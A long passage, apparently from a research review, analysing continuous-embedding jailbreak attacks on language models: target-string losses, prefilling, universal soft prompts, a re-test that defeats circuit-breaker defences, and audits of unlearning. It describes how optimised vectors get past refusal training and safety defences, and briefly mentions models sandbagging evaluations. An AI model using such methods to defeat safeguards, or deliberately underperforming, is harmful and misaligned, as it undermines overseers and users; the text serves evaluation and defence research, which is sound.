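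The centre of the vocabulary carries no particular meaning either. mwatkins put vectors that match no token into a prompt asking for a dictionary definition. For the mean embedding, GPT-J answered "a person who is a member of a group". A follow-up post, *What's up with all the non-Mormons?*, extended the experiment to a total of sixteen models without chat training. Several gave almost the same answer for their own mean embedding, and many gave it even when the quotation marks in the prompt were empty. Similar definitions were also common for random points very close to the mean or very far from it. The prompt's wording makes a dictionary-style answer likely, but the answers suggest that a model handles the middle of the box much like a blank.

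The box also doesn't separate vectors that a model can use from those it can't. Kielian and colleagues trained a single linear layer to turn recorded speech into input vectors, which an unmodified language model then transcribed. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, these vectors were nearly 13 times as long as the average token embedding, too long to fit in a box with α = 10, but the model could still transcribe whole sentences from them.

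A limit could still help preserve a request indirectly. With fewer ways to make the target likely, the optimiser might have to find an input that works like an ordinary question about roses. But a box that extends several times further than the tokens, with every coordinate still free, allows many other solutions. Passing a success rule that accepts irrelevant text doesn't show which kind of solution the optimiser found.

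Changing the loss is a more direct approach. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), also co-written by Geisler, keeps both projections but replaces the fixed target string with an objective based on the meaning of the model's possible replies. Geisler and co-authors report that this doubled the success rate on Llama 3 and raised it from 2% to 50% on a version with an added defence.

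A limit on distance can contain information about a request only if it is centred on that request. Li and colleagues do this by penalising distance from the original prompt's embeddings, so the penalty for a question about roses differs from the penalty for one about bicycles.

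## Where does the specific request go when there is no prompt?

Suppose someone wants to know how to make leek soup for six people without cream. In an ordinary chat, the question is in the prompt, and every word of the reply can depend on it. In from-scratch optimisation, the model never receives the question. The optimiser works from the model's weights, a random starting input and a target string, such as "Sure, here is a recipe for leek soup". The reply is still about leek soup because the target names it, but nothing mentions six people or cream, so the recipe will meet those requirements only by chance.

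With a target of just "Sure, here is", the dish would be lost too. Suppose a second person wanted to mend a bicycle and used the same short target, model and random start. The two optimisers would do identical calculations and finish with identical vectors, so those vectors couldn't encode either the soup request or the bicycle request.

### Three kinds of loss

A request can get lost in the input, which may not encode it, or in the reply. The reply may be off topic, meaning it is readable but answers something else, or degenerate, meaning it repeats itself or makes no sense.

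Li and colleagues found both kinds of reply when they read outputs that a search for refusal phrases had wrongly counted as successes. One reply to a dangerous request opened by agreeing and then listed flour, water, salt and baking powder. Another repeated a two-letter string for 256 tokens. A third turned a request for a computer program into a screenplay about students at their keyboards, which kept the subject but did not provide the program. All three attacks had kept the request in the prompt in some form, so its presence does not guarantee that the reply will answer it.

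A from-scratch input may encode nothing about soup, yet the model may still produce a good soup recipe because it has just written "leek soup" and continues from there. An on-topic reply therefore doesn't prove that the optimised vectors encode the request.

### What the loss leaves out

Let y be the target string and c everything the model writes after it. The probability of the whole reply splits into two factors:

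p(y, c | E) = p(y | E) × p(c | E, y)

The loss depends only on the first factor. If the target has 10 tokens and the recipe after it has 300, the loss covers about 3% of the reply.

*AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point by writing the probability of the opening as a sum over every possible continuation. Soup recipes, cake recipes and nonsense all count equally towards that sum if they follow the target. The table below shows three invented inputs for the leek soup target.

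| Input | Probability of the target | Loss | Soup recipe after the target | Cake recipe after the target | Repetition after the target | Chance of the target plus a soup recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The loss can't separate A from B, and it ranks C first, although C almost never leads to a soup recipe.

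The second factor depends on y as well as E, and this is the only way the request can affect the rest of the reply. Once the model has produced the target, it continues from those words. *Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and Zou, 2024) shows this happening with harmless sentences. Cherepanova and Zou used the token-swapping search of Zou and colleagues to build entire 20-token inputs, starting from a row of exclamation marks. Their 800 targets included the first sentences of Wikipedia articles, news headlines and lines from office emails.

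The successful inputs looked like gibberish, but the model often continued sensibly after producing the target text. After a sentence placing Hennepin Avenue in Minneapolis, it added that the avenue was a significant road and a major transport artery, and after a line thanking someone for news about a deal, that it would update its records. The paper's main text prints five successes in which the model wrote more than the target, and all five stayed on the subject.

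The input still affected what the model wrote next. One target described a genus of worms, and the model added that people commonly call them "stophibian". The gibberish input contained the fragment "Steophib", which is probably where the name came from.

On average, only about two of each input's 20 tokens also appeared in its target, and sharing more tokens did not make success significantly more likely. Removing or replacing a single token broke over 70% of the successful inputs, whereas an ordinary question would usually still work with a word missing. The experiment shows that the subject can carry over from the target, but the targets were statements with no question behind them, so it can't show whether the model would have answered a specific request.

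### Many inputs fit the same opening

The toy model from the first section shows how inputs with the same loss can lead to different outputs. Its input has two coordinates, and the probability of the target depends only on s = 3e₁ − e₂. The inputs (0.2, 0.4) and (1, 2.8) both give s = 0.2, so both have a loss of 0.60. Suppose the model continues with a soup recipe when e₂ is below 1 and a cake recipe when it is above 1. The first input would then lead to soup and the second to cake, but the loss would not favour either. Which input the optimiser reached would depend on its random start and the path it took.

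The same problem occurs in real models, where the vectors have far more coordinates. Kuratov and colleagues fitted single vectors to 64-token passages, repeating the process several times per passage from different random starting values. They compared the vectors' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Pairs of vectors for the same passage almost never scored above 0.8, and their scores overlapped heavily with those of pairs for different passages. They also tested points on the straight line between two vectors that each reproduced the same passage perfectly. In every case they examined, some of these points produced errors.

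The solutions are therefore scattered, and no single region of the space corresponds to a given passage. Kuratov and colleagues did not study what the model writes after the passage ends, so their result doesn't show how much the continuations vary.

*Why is prompting hard?* (2025) studies models that predict sequences of ones and zeros, where every prompt up to a given length can be scored. Many prompts scored almost as well as the best one, and their number grew as the length limit rose. Choosing the best prompt from sampled data mostly gave the right answer when prompts had at most five symbols, but with longer prompts the choice was further from the true best and its proportion of ones was inconsistent. A prompt can therefore score almost perfectly and still reveal little about what the ideal prompt looks like.

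### Storing an answer instead of asking for it

When someone types a question, the model supplies the answer, but an input embedding optimised from scratch can contain enough information to make the model write out a text the attacker already has.

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much text an attacker can dictate in this way. Fort used random tokens as the target output, so the output could not answer any question. On Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, changing one token's vector let Fort dictate about 120 output tokens exactly, with a success rate of 50%. The number of output tokens Fort could dictate grew in proportion to the number of vectors changed, and shrank in proportion when Fort changed only a half, a quarter or an eighth of the coordinates.

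At that rate, a 20-token target would use about a sixth of one vector's capacity. If the rate held for 40 vectors, which is more than Fort tried on this model, the target would use less than half a percent of their total capacity.

Fort also put random text between the altered vector and the output. In a smaller model, 100 tokens of it did not noticeably weaken control over the output, and even after about 2,000 tokens one vector could still determine around eight output tokens.

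Kuratov and colleagues provide evidence that the stored text doesn't have to come from the model's training data. Their longest perfect reconstructions with Llama-3.1-8B were the same length for old novels, which were probably in its training data, as for fan fiction published after October 2024. They also measured how much information the vector added beyond what the model could predict from the text itself, and found about 4,900 bits for novels and 4,500 for random words. The vector adds roughly the same amount in both cases, but the model can store a longer stretch of a novel than of random words because it can predict more of the novel unaided.

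*Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can mislead researchers. Unlearning is training that tries to remove particular information from a model. Some researchers had used optimised vectors to check whether the information was still there. Chen and colleagues tested this method with questions about fictional authors. They kept each question as text, added optimised vectors after it and counted how many vectors it took to produce the correct answer. A version of Llama 2 trained on the facts needed 2.95 vectors on average. The original model, which had not been trained on them, needed 3.07, and the versions that had undergone unlearning needed between 3.06 and 3.40. None of the differences was statistically significant, so extracting an answer this way did not show that the model had ever been trained on it.

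In another test they removed the question and optimised the vectors only to produce random strings. One vector could produce 150 characters, and ten could produce over 400. (The paper's introduction gives these lengths in tokens, but the experiment counted characters.) Some runs failed and had to be restarted from new random vectors, up to ten times for a single string. When Cherepanova and Zou tried to produce random token strings from inputs made of real tokens, they succeeded less than 3% of the time. Real tokens seem to work best when the model is already likely to write the target text, while free vectors seem to depend much less on this.

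Storing text in the embeddings is of limited use to an attacker who wants an answer, because the optimiser can store only text that the attacker supplies. In a from-scratch attack, that text is the opening of the response, so anything new has to come from the model's continuation.

### Writing the opening by hand

Someone who runs an open model can skip the optimisation, write "Sure, here is a recipe for leek soup" at the start of the model's reply, and let the model continue. This is called prefilling. It guarantees the opening, which is equivalent to a loss of zero, and the prompt can still contain the full question, including the six people and the missing cream.

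Zhu and colleagues ran 800 attacks with optimised text on four chat models and labelled the replies by hand. About 90% failed. Inputs with a lower loss led to fewer outright refusals but more incomplete or unfaithful replies, so the failure rate stayed above 80%. One reply answered a dangerous request with gardening advice, through a pun on "plant". They then used prefilling to test what a perfect loss achieves.

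Prefilling ended the outright refusals, but incomplete and unfaithful replies were still common, even though the opening repeated the request. The overall success rate was not much higher than with the optimised text. All the requests were harmful, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that developers have trained newer models to correct themselves after such an opening, so a harmless request, such as one for a soup recipe, would probably fare better. Even so, the experiment separates the two factors, because prefilling guarantees the opening and what follows can still be poor.

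Compared with prefilling, from-scratch optimisation can add only the effect the vectors have on the text after the target. They might make a later refusal less likely, but they might also make the text worse, as the repetition in Xu's longer runs suggests. This could be tested by writing the same 60 openings into replies to an empty prompt, and then into replies to random, unoptimised vectors. If prefilling did as well, the optimisation would have no advantage over typing the openings. *Continuous Embedding Attacks via Clipped Inputs in Jailbreaking Large Language Models* reports neither comparison.

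Optimisation has a clearer purpose when an attacker controls some of the input vectors but can't write any of the model's reply. Fort gives two examples: systems that retrieve documents and pass them to the model as vectors, and models that convert images into vectors.

### Irrelevant input, or no connection?

The paper on clipped inputs claims that once the target is fixed, "the nature and format of the initial input become irrelevant". Li and colleagues object that an input built this way "has no connection to any specific harmful request". The two claims are partly about different things, since the first concerns what the optimiser needs to reach the target and the second concerns what the finished input represents.

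Random tokens and random vectors gave similar success rates early in the runs, so the paper's claim holds fairly well for the kind of starting input. It doesn't hold for input length, which strongly affected success rates in the long unclipped runs even though the targets stayed the same.

Li and colleagues are right that the input can't reflect any detail missing from the target, so their objection fully holds for a target like "Sure, here is". But each of the 60 targets belonged to a particular question and usually named its subject, which indirectly connected the input to the question. Neither paper establishes empirically whether that connection is enough.

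### Scoring more than the opening

An ideal loss would cover every reply that answers the request. Zhu and colleagues write this as the negative logarithm of the total probability of all replies a judge would accept. The judge reads the request alongside the reply, so the request would affect the optimisation even if the input began as random numbers. Nobody can compute this total, because there are too many acceptable replies.

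Researchers have tried several approximations. The REINFORCE attack described earlier uses an objective based on the meaning of possible replies, and *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) also targets a meaning that many wordings share. Zhu and colleagues keep a fixed opening but choose one that the model tends to follow with a complete answer. On Llama 3, this raised the success rate of an added suffix from 16% to 70%, under a judge that rejected incomplete and unfaithful replies. Optimising the entire prompt raised it to 80%. These results fit the idea that a well-chosen target can specify much of a request, although the prompts consisted of real tokens, which give an optimiser less freedom than vectors do.

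In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) used whole replies as the target. They gave a model an ordinary prompt, such as "Name two ways to aerate soil", and collected 100 replies. They then searched for a different prompt that made those replies as likely as possible. A prompt that led to the right opening but then to unrelated text would score badly, because the loss covered the full text of each reply.

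They judged each new prompt by how much the replies to it differed statistically from the replies to the original. For comparison, they showed GPT-4 the 100 replies and asked it to guess the prompt. When the search started from arbitrary tokens, it found a prompt closer to the original than GPT-4's guess in 54% of cases. When it started from GPT-4's guess, this rose to 92%. In a separate check on 100 prompts found by starting from GPT-4's guesses, GPT-4 rated 71 of Vicuna-7B's replies as faithful answers to the original prompt and seven as complete failures.

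A search from an arbitrary start can therefore keep the request if the loss covers enough of the reply. But the method needs good replies to copy. If the model refuses the original prompt, most of the 100 samples will be refusals, and the search will find another prompt that the model refuses.

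## What happens when the request stays as text and free vectors are added?

Suppose the person who wants leek soup types out the full question. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn and colleagues leave such a question unchanged. The software converts it to embeddings as usual and adds a few free vectors after them, and the optimiser changes only the added vectors. The model still receives every detail of the question, even if the target string is just "Sure, here is".

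The loss is −log p(y | e‖v), where e stands for the question's embeddings, v for the added vectors, and e‖v for the two joined end to end. The researchers put no limit on how far v can move, because they wanted to find the worst output a model could produce.

### One set of vectors for many requests

An individual attack fits new vectors to each request. A universal attack fits a single set to N requests at once, by lowering their average loss:

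L(v) = −(1/N) × [log p(y₁ | e₁‖v) + … + log p(y_N | e_N‖v)]

Here yᵢ is the whole target string for request i, and the same v follows every request.

The universal attack gives clearer evidence of where the request is stored. Suppose someone fits v to questions about soup and bicycles, then places it after a question about roses. Because v can't contain anything about roses, any pruning directions in the model's answer must come from the question or from an opening that names the subject.

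Schwinn and colleagues fitted shared vectors to half of HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and tested them on the other half. A judge model counted 91.6% of Llama 2's replies as successes. Vectors fitted to each request separately reached 100% on all five models in the main comparison, but a request counted as a success in that comparison if any of 20 replies, taken at intervals during the optimisation, passed the judge.

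The targets may have helped, since HarmBench targets usually name the subject of the request. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers generated 100 tokens after the instruction, the vectors and the target. Read literally, this means the model received the target as the start of its response, as in prefilling.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem by using the same target, "Sure, the answer is", for every question, so the target couldn't indicate which answer to give. The models had learned facts about fictional authors and then undergone unlearning. Without added vectors, they scored 0.28 and 0.26 on ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a reply shares with a reference answer. With shared vectors, they scored between 0.50 and 0.54, even though only the question's text identified the author to write about.

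### Overfitting with the question in place

Optimising the question's own vectors as well would give the attacker more numbers to adjust. But according to a caption in the preprint by Schwinn and colleagues, doing so risks overfitting, which could make the text worse. The published version drops that sentence, and neither version tests the claim.

Adding vectors after the question did not prevent overfitting either. The researchers attacked a version of Llama 2 that its developers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They asked it 55 questions about the books and optimised the vectors towards target responses that agreed to answer but did not contain the answer. A question counted as solved if the right name appeared at any step of the optimisation. In some runs, they also converted the activations of the model's intermediate layers into words, which gave each attempt more chances to include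 the name.

| Vectors fitted to | Layers read | 1 vector | 5 vectors | 20 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question | All | 25.5% | 21.8% | 20% |
| One question | Last only | 20% | 16.4% | 14.5% |
| All questions | All | 30.9% | 30.9% | 25.5% |
| All questions | Last only | 25.5% | 25.5% | 16.4% |

In the first row, going from one vector to 20 lowers the number of solved questions only from 14 to 11. But the other rows also fall, and the drop is steeper on questions that the optimiser had not seen. When the researchers fitted shared vectors to a quarter of the questions and read only the last layer, 23.8% of the remaining questions were solved with one vector and 7.1% with 20, or about ten questions and three.

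Sharing the vectors helped at every length. Schwinn and colleagues see this as regularisation, because a vector that has to work for 55 questions is less able to fit the wording of one target. Extra vectors don't always hurt, and they made no clear difference in the experiment on fictional authors. When the aim was to overcome refusals in Llama 2, the preprint reports that going from one vector to 20 raised the success rate of individual attacks from 53.8% to 68.5%. Success was judged by checking for refusal phrases at the first step where the target appeared.

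### How much had the model forgotten?

Without an attack, the model answered 3.6% of the Harry Potter questions, compared with 34.5% for the standard Llama 2. The best attack reached 30.9%, but it had many attempts per question while the standard model had one, so comparing the two scores may overstate how much the attack recovered.

Repeated sampling alone achieves much of this. The researchers sampled 100 replies to each question from the unlearned model, with no added vectors. At the best of five randomness settings, the right answer appeared at least once for 27.8% of the questions. The best attack that read only the last layer, as ordinary sampling does, reached 25.5%. The answer did appear more often per attempt with the vectors, in 9.7% of the attempts that triggered the target compared with 3.6% of the sampled replies.

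Chen and colleagues showed that optimised vectors can extract an answer from a model that never learned it. The unlearned Harry Potter model needed between 4.1 and 6.5 vectors on average, depending on the prompt format, and Llama 3, without this unlearning, needed 5.6. The differences were not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues' optimiser received the answer as its target, so the vectors could simply store it. Schwinn and colleagues ruled this out by withholding the answer from the optimiser.

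When the researchers asked the unlearned model for the village near Hogwarts, it wrote about an invented "Harry Snow" series. With added vectors, it correctly named Hogsmeade but placed the village beside an enchanted forest of the same name. The question was still intact and the correct name came from the model, but the success rule ignored the invented forest. The researchers acknowledge that they did not check whether this kind of target makes models invent more.

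They also tested whether shared vectors could help a model recall text it was trained on. They fitted vectors to 527 pairs of sentences from the first Harry Potter book, then gave Llama 3 the first sentence of each of 100 other pairs. Adding the vectors raised the ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap, from 0.11 to 0.22 for the second sentence. The vectors could not have stored those sentences, because they were fitted without them. However, vectors that only made the model imitate the book's style and repeat its characters' names would also raise the score.

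### Why fluent replies can still be irrelevant

Free vectors might be expected to make a model's writing worse. To check, Schwinn and colleagues measured *perplexity*, which shows how predictable a language model finds a text:

perplexity = exp(average of −log p over the tokens)

If every token has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If every token has a probability of 0.98, it is about 1.02. Replies produced under attack had lower perplexity than ordinary replies on every model tested, most clearly on Mistral. (The paper's plots include values below 1, which this formula can't produce, so they probably show its logarithm.)

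Low perplexity doesn't mean a reply answers the question. The researchers scored only the reply, without the instruction or the target, so a well-written cake recipe would get the same score whether the user asked about cake or roses. Repetition can score better than good prose, because after "cut cut cut cut" another "cut" is easy to predict.

In the Harry Potter experiment, attacks with larger vectors tended to have higher perplexity and lower success rates, which fits the idea that vectors far from their starting point disrupt the model.

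The paper also prints three replies, chosen at random from those with low perplexity and a raised toxicity score. In one, the user asked about a violent crime and the model wrote a fluent guide to fraud. The reply's first sentence already named fraud. If that sentence was the target, it belonged to a different request, and the model followed it instead of the question.

A reply that doesn't refuse may still fail to provide what the user asked for. When Li and colleagues tested this method on Llama-3.2 in 2026, its success rate was 83% if any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but 18% if two judge models had to agree that the attack had succeeded.

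### The circuit-breaker re-test

Andy Zou, who led the work on token-swapping search, later helped develop a defence against such attacks. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) trains a model so that its internal activations depart from those of the original model when it begins to write something harmful. The training compares the model's activations with those of a frozen copy. On harmful text, the loss is the cosine similarity between the two, with negative values counted as zero, which pushes the new activations to become unrelated to the old ones. On ordinary text, the loss is the L2 distance between them, which keeps them close. A harmful reply should then turn into a refusal or nonsense, whatever input caused it.

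Circuit breakers seemed to withstand added vectors. The attack succeeded on 92.1% of requests for an ordinary Mistral model and 80.4% for Llama 3, but on only 15.7% and 9.6% for the versions with circuit breakers.

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, thought these figures were suspiciously low and repeated the test with the original code. They noticed that the models produced the target correctly and then continued with more "x" tokens, which the first team had used as the starting point for its vectors. Schwinn and Geisler started instead from an English passage that urged the model to cooperate but named no particular request, and they replaced plain gradient descent with signed steps. They also generated a reply after every five steps, for a total of 20 replies per request, and counted a request as a success if the judge model classified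 any reply as harmful.

| Attack | Mistral | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama 3 | Llama 3 with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled opening | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Added vectors, original test | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| New optimiser and starting text | not reported | 57.2% | not reported | 51.7% |
| The same, with 20 replies per request | not reported | 100% | not reported | 100% |

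On the ordinary models, prefilling (writing the opening by hand) worked slightly better than optimising vectors, so an attacker would gain nothing from the extra work. On the protected models, prefilling mostly failed, while the improved vectors succeeded more than half the time. Both methods keep the request as text, so the difference probably comes from how the vectors affect what the model writes after the opening.

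The original result was hard to interpret because a working circuit breaker and a failed attack can produce the same output. When a model writes the target and then a row of "x" tokens, the defence may have interrupted it, or the starting vectors may have made it repeat "x". Schwinn and colleagues also found elsewhere that starting from one repeated character often made the model repeat that character. The re-test shows that the attack's design accounted for much of the low success rate, but not whether the starting text or the optimiser mattered more, because Schwinn and Geisler changed both at once.

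### What a 100% success rate shows

Allowing 20 replies makes the test much easier to pass. If each reply had an independent 15% chance of success, 96% of requests would succeed at least once. Replies from the same run are not independent, but the calculation shows that a 100% success rate is compatible with individual replies failing often. Allowing 20 replies also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly passed 5% of failed replies would produce at least one false success for 64% of requests.

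Schwinn and Geisler therefore checked some verdicts by hand. Among 20 randomly chosen replies, the judge had wrongly counted one as harmful, but other replies to the same request were real successes. Among 20 that the judge had rejected, three should have counted as harmful. They concluded that the judge was probably not inflating the success rate. The direction of these errors supports that conclusion, though the sample is small.

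One working attack is enough to refute a claim that a defence stops attacks of that kind. The attack optimised only for the opening of the reply, so the harmful content after it came from the models, and circuit-breaker training had not removed their ability to write it. But the result does not show that the training was useless. Schwinn and Geisler also reached a 100% success rate on Llama 2, Vicuna and an ordinary Mistral model, so this test can't show which models are more resistant. Success rates for a single reply would allow a better comparison, but the re-test doesn't include them for the ordinary models.

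Both teams regard added vectors as an unrealistically strong threat to closed models, because users can't supply them. Schwinn and Geisler recommend the attack mainly as a sanity check. In image research, an attacker who can change the input without limit should always succeed, so a low success rate suggests a badly designed attack. They concede that this reasoning may not apply directly to language models. The argument is more convincing for the target string than for the text after it, because the loss doesn't cover that text.

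### Counting vectors to measure ability

Added vectors can also help researchers find out what a model is able to do. An ordinary prompt may fail to bring out an ability that the model has, and a model might even *sandbag*, or deliberately underperform. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, proposes counting how many free vectors it takes to produce a behaviour. For a model M, a set of examples D and a loss threshold T, the distance to the behaviour is

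C(M, D, T) = the smallest n for which L(M, D, n) ≤ T

where L(M, D, n) is the loss with n fitted vectors. With a threshold of 1, for example, a model with 70 million parameters could repeat a single token when given four vectors (loss 0.0004) but not one (loss 1.81). Nordby did not try two or three. A model with 160 million parameters needed only one.

| Task and model size | No vectors | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
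|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating one token, 410 million | 19.8 | 0.158 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |
| Finding a path on a grid, 410 million | 3.69 | 1.08 | 0.635 | 0.544 | 0.588 |
| Predicting chess moves, 160 million | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.01 |

Repetition is very easy to trigger, which may help explain why badly fitted vectors so often lead to it. Chess was much harder. The loss kept falling as the number of vectors rose to 1,024, where it reached 0.91, but the model still struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suspects that the vectors improved superficial features such as the format of the moves, and that the model had little chess ability to reveal.

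*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls fine-tuning the most widely adopted way to bring out hidden abilities. Nordby objects that fine-tuning changes the model and may teach it something new. Chen and colleagues' results show the same risk for vectors fitted to a single answer. Nordby reduces this risk by fitting vectors to many examples and measuring the loss on others. *Steerable by Design* (2026) also shares its vectors across inputs. It uses four to test whether an attacker can undo a model's steering towards a chosen concept. Its loss covers whole replies, so the optimiser can't succeed by changing only the opening.

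Failing to find suitable vectors doesn't prove that the model lacks an ability. Nordby's runs were sensitive to their settings, and because the experiments ran on a single graphics card, many stopped before the loss had levelled off.

Nordby also used added vectors to make a small chat model, TinyLlama, predict ordinary web text again, as it had done before its chat training. With 64 vectors, its loss fell from 2.334 to 2.294, close to the 2.285 that the original model reached with 64 vectors of its own. Nordby then asked the chat model how to tell someone that you forgot their birthday. It gave advice without the vectors, but with them it invented a different question, about project ideas for high school students, and answered that. The birthday question was still in the input as text, but the optimiser had fitted the vectors to predict web pages, and the loss did not reward answering the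 user.

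## Can the prompt's own vectors be changed without losing the request?

An attacker can also change the question's own vectors instead of adding new ones. In "How do I make leek soup for six people without cream?", the vectors for "six" and "cream" would move along with all the others. If they moved far enough, the model might no longer treat them as those words. To prevent this, the optimiser needs an anchor that holds each vector near the token it came from.

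### A ball and a penalty

A hard anchor puts a perturbation ball around every token. If eᵢ is the original embedding of token i and eᵢ′ is the optimised vector, the rule is

‖eᵢ′ − eᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every i

After each step, the program moves any vector that has left its ball back to the edge. Suppose the token "soup" has the embedding (0.30, −0.10) and a step takes it to (0.36, −0.02). The difference, (0.06, 0.08), has an L2 norm of 0.10. If ε is 0.05, the program halves the difference to (0.03, 0.04), and the vector becomes (0.33, −0.06). With an L-infinity ball of the same radius, it would cut each coordinate of the difference to 0.05, giving (0.35, −0.05). Unlike the L2 rule, this can change the direction of the move.

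A soft anchor uses a distance penalty like the one described earlier, but measures the distance from the prompt's original embeddings, E₀:

L(E) + λ‖E − E₀‖²

In the soup example the squared distance is 0.01, so with λ = 10 the move adds 0.1 to the loss. The optimiser will still make the move if doing so lowers the target's loss by more than 0.1. A penalty doesn't rule out any distance, so it keeps the vectors close only if λ is large compared with how much moving them can lower the target's loss.

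Tokens lie far apart, so a fairly large ball can still contain only one of them. *LLaCO* (2026) found that the average cosine similarity between a token and its closest neighbour ranged from 0.23 to 0.49 across eight models. Even at 0.49, a vector has to move by about half its own length before its direction is closer to the neighbour's than to its original direction. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) uses much smaller balls to train models to resist attacks, with a radius of 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length.

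Some tokens have much closer neighbours than is typical. In BERT-tiny, a very small language model, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) found a median L-infinity distance of 0.106 between a token and its nearest neighbour, but only 0.030 for the closest pair. Any vector that moves by less than half of that, 0.015 in each coordinate, stays nearest to its own token. The bounds used in the paper, 0.001 and 0.002, are well below this threshold.

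### Changing a harmful request in place

Li and colleagues use the soft anchor. They suggest that earlier researchers avoided changing a prompt's own vectors because they assumed this would destroy the request. They set out to show that this assumption was wrong.

Their program adjusts all of the prompt's embeddings, including those for the chat template (the fixed markers that software puts around a user's message). It stops if the reply contains no refusal phrase. Otherwise, it restarts from the original embeddings with a differently worded target, making up to four attempts in total.

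The researchers ran this on 840 harmful requests from two benchmarks, with four open models (Vicuna, Llama 2, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2). They then replaced each optimised vector with the vocabulary token whose embedding was closest, measured here by cosine similarity. This step, called nearest-token projection, returned the original text every time.

The projected text is used only for reporting. The model's input is the optimised vectors, and pasting the recovered text into a chat window would send the ordinary request. The result therefore shows that every vector stayed closer in direction to its own token than to any other, which is weaker than showing that it kept its meaning.

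### The penalty or the small steps?

The paper attributes the unchanged text to the small size of the changes to the vectors, but the penalty may have done little to keep them small. The optimiser, Adam, rescales each coordinate's gradient so that a step is usually no larger than a chosen size. With 100 steps of 0.0003, a coordinate can move by roughly 0.03 at most. In Xu's unclipped runs from scratch, the corresponding limit was 9, or 300 times as far.

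Li and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 0.0001. Suppose a prompt has 30 tokens with 4,096 coordinates each, and every coordinate moves by the full 0.03 that the step budget allows. The squared distance is 30 × 4,096 × 0.0009, or about 111, so the penalty adds 0.011 to the loss. The optimiser could offset that by raising the target's probability by about 1%, for example from 0.500 to 0.506, so even the largest possible penalty for a prompt of this length would hardly deter any useful move.

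The penalty could still matter for coordinates that barely affect the target. Adam enlarges small gradients as well as shrinking large ones, so where the target contributes almost no gradient, the penalty's weak pull back towards the original could decide the direction of the step.

The step budget doesn't guarantee that the text stays unchanged either. An embedding with 4,096 coordinates, each about 0.02 in size, has a length of about 1.28. If every coordinate moved by 0.03, the vector would move 1.92, which is more than its own length and potentially far enough to reach another token. If each coordinate instead moved up or down at random at every step, it would typically end about 0.003 from where it began, and the vector would move about 0.19, or 15% of its length. The real distance probably lies between 0.19 and 1.92, but the paper doesn't report how far the vectors moved.

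The restarts help keep the distance down, because four attempts without a reset could move a coordinate by up to 0.12. Li and colleagues give this as one reason for restarting each time. They also hope that a new start will escape whatever made the last attempt fail.

No experiment in the paper separates the effects of the two anchors. Its ablation, a test that removes or varies one part of a method at a time, compares success after one to four attempts with the same penalty and step size. Rerunning the method with λ = 0 would show whether the penalty contributes anything. Keeping the penalty and taking ten times as many steps would show whether the penalty alone can keep the vectors near their original values.

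An experiment with harmless prompts suggests that optimised vectors can stay near their tokens without a ball or penalty to keep them there. *EmbedGrad* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) optimised the embeddings of ordinary instructions, such as "please reason step by step", to improve a model's answers. Every optimised vector was still closest to its own token, and the accuracy of a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, rose from 14.7% to 59.0% on a set of 500 problems.

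Hou and colleagues got their best results from only five to ten passes through the training examples, and warn that longer runs overfit and could make the instruction's meaning drift. This fits the idea that stopping early is itself an anchor. But their experiment is a less demanding test of whether a request survives, because the optimiser changed only the general instruction and left the embeddings of the problem that followed it unchanged.

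In *Embedding Poisoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that as they moved a harmful prompt's vectors further from their original values, the replies changed from refusals to a mixture of outcomes, and then to off-topic or garbled text.

### Did four-fifths of the replies keep the request?

Li and colleagues had two judge models read all 3,360 replies, and sorted the replies as follows.

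| Outcome | Share of replies | What it suggests about the request |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges call the reply harmful | 63.6% | Probably kept, though the judges were looking for harm |
| The judges disagree | 13.9% | Unclear |
| Both call it safe, and it contains a refusal phrase | 3.4% | Perhaps recognised, but not answered |
| Both call it safe, and it contains no refusal phrase | 19.0% | Often lost, but not always |

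The paper adds up the first three rows, which total 80.9%, and concludes that roughly four-fifths of the replies did not drift into off-topic or meaningless text. But only the first row contains replies that both judges accepted as harmful. Disagreement between the judges about harm is weak evidence of what a reply was about. A refusal may show that the model recognised a disallowed request, but "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" would fit thousands of different requests.

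Even the 63.6% only indirectly measures how many replies kept the request. The judges saw the request next to the reply, but their task was to decide whether the reply provided harmful content, defined as actionable harmful information, "even partially". A reply about a different crime from the one in the request could therefore count as harmful. The judges were also told to mark off-topic replies as safe, which should have excluded some of these cases, but they had no instructions for a reply that was both off-topic and harmful.

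Other errors make the last row overstate the loss. It includes changes of genre, such as the screenplay described earlier, which kept the subject. It also includes refusals in Chinese, which appeared in one of the competing attacks. A search for English refusal phrases misses these, even though the model had clearly recognised the request. Li and colleagues found these patterns by reading examples and did not count how often each occurred.

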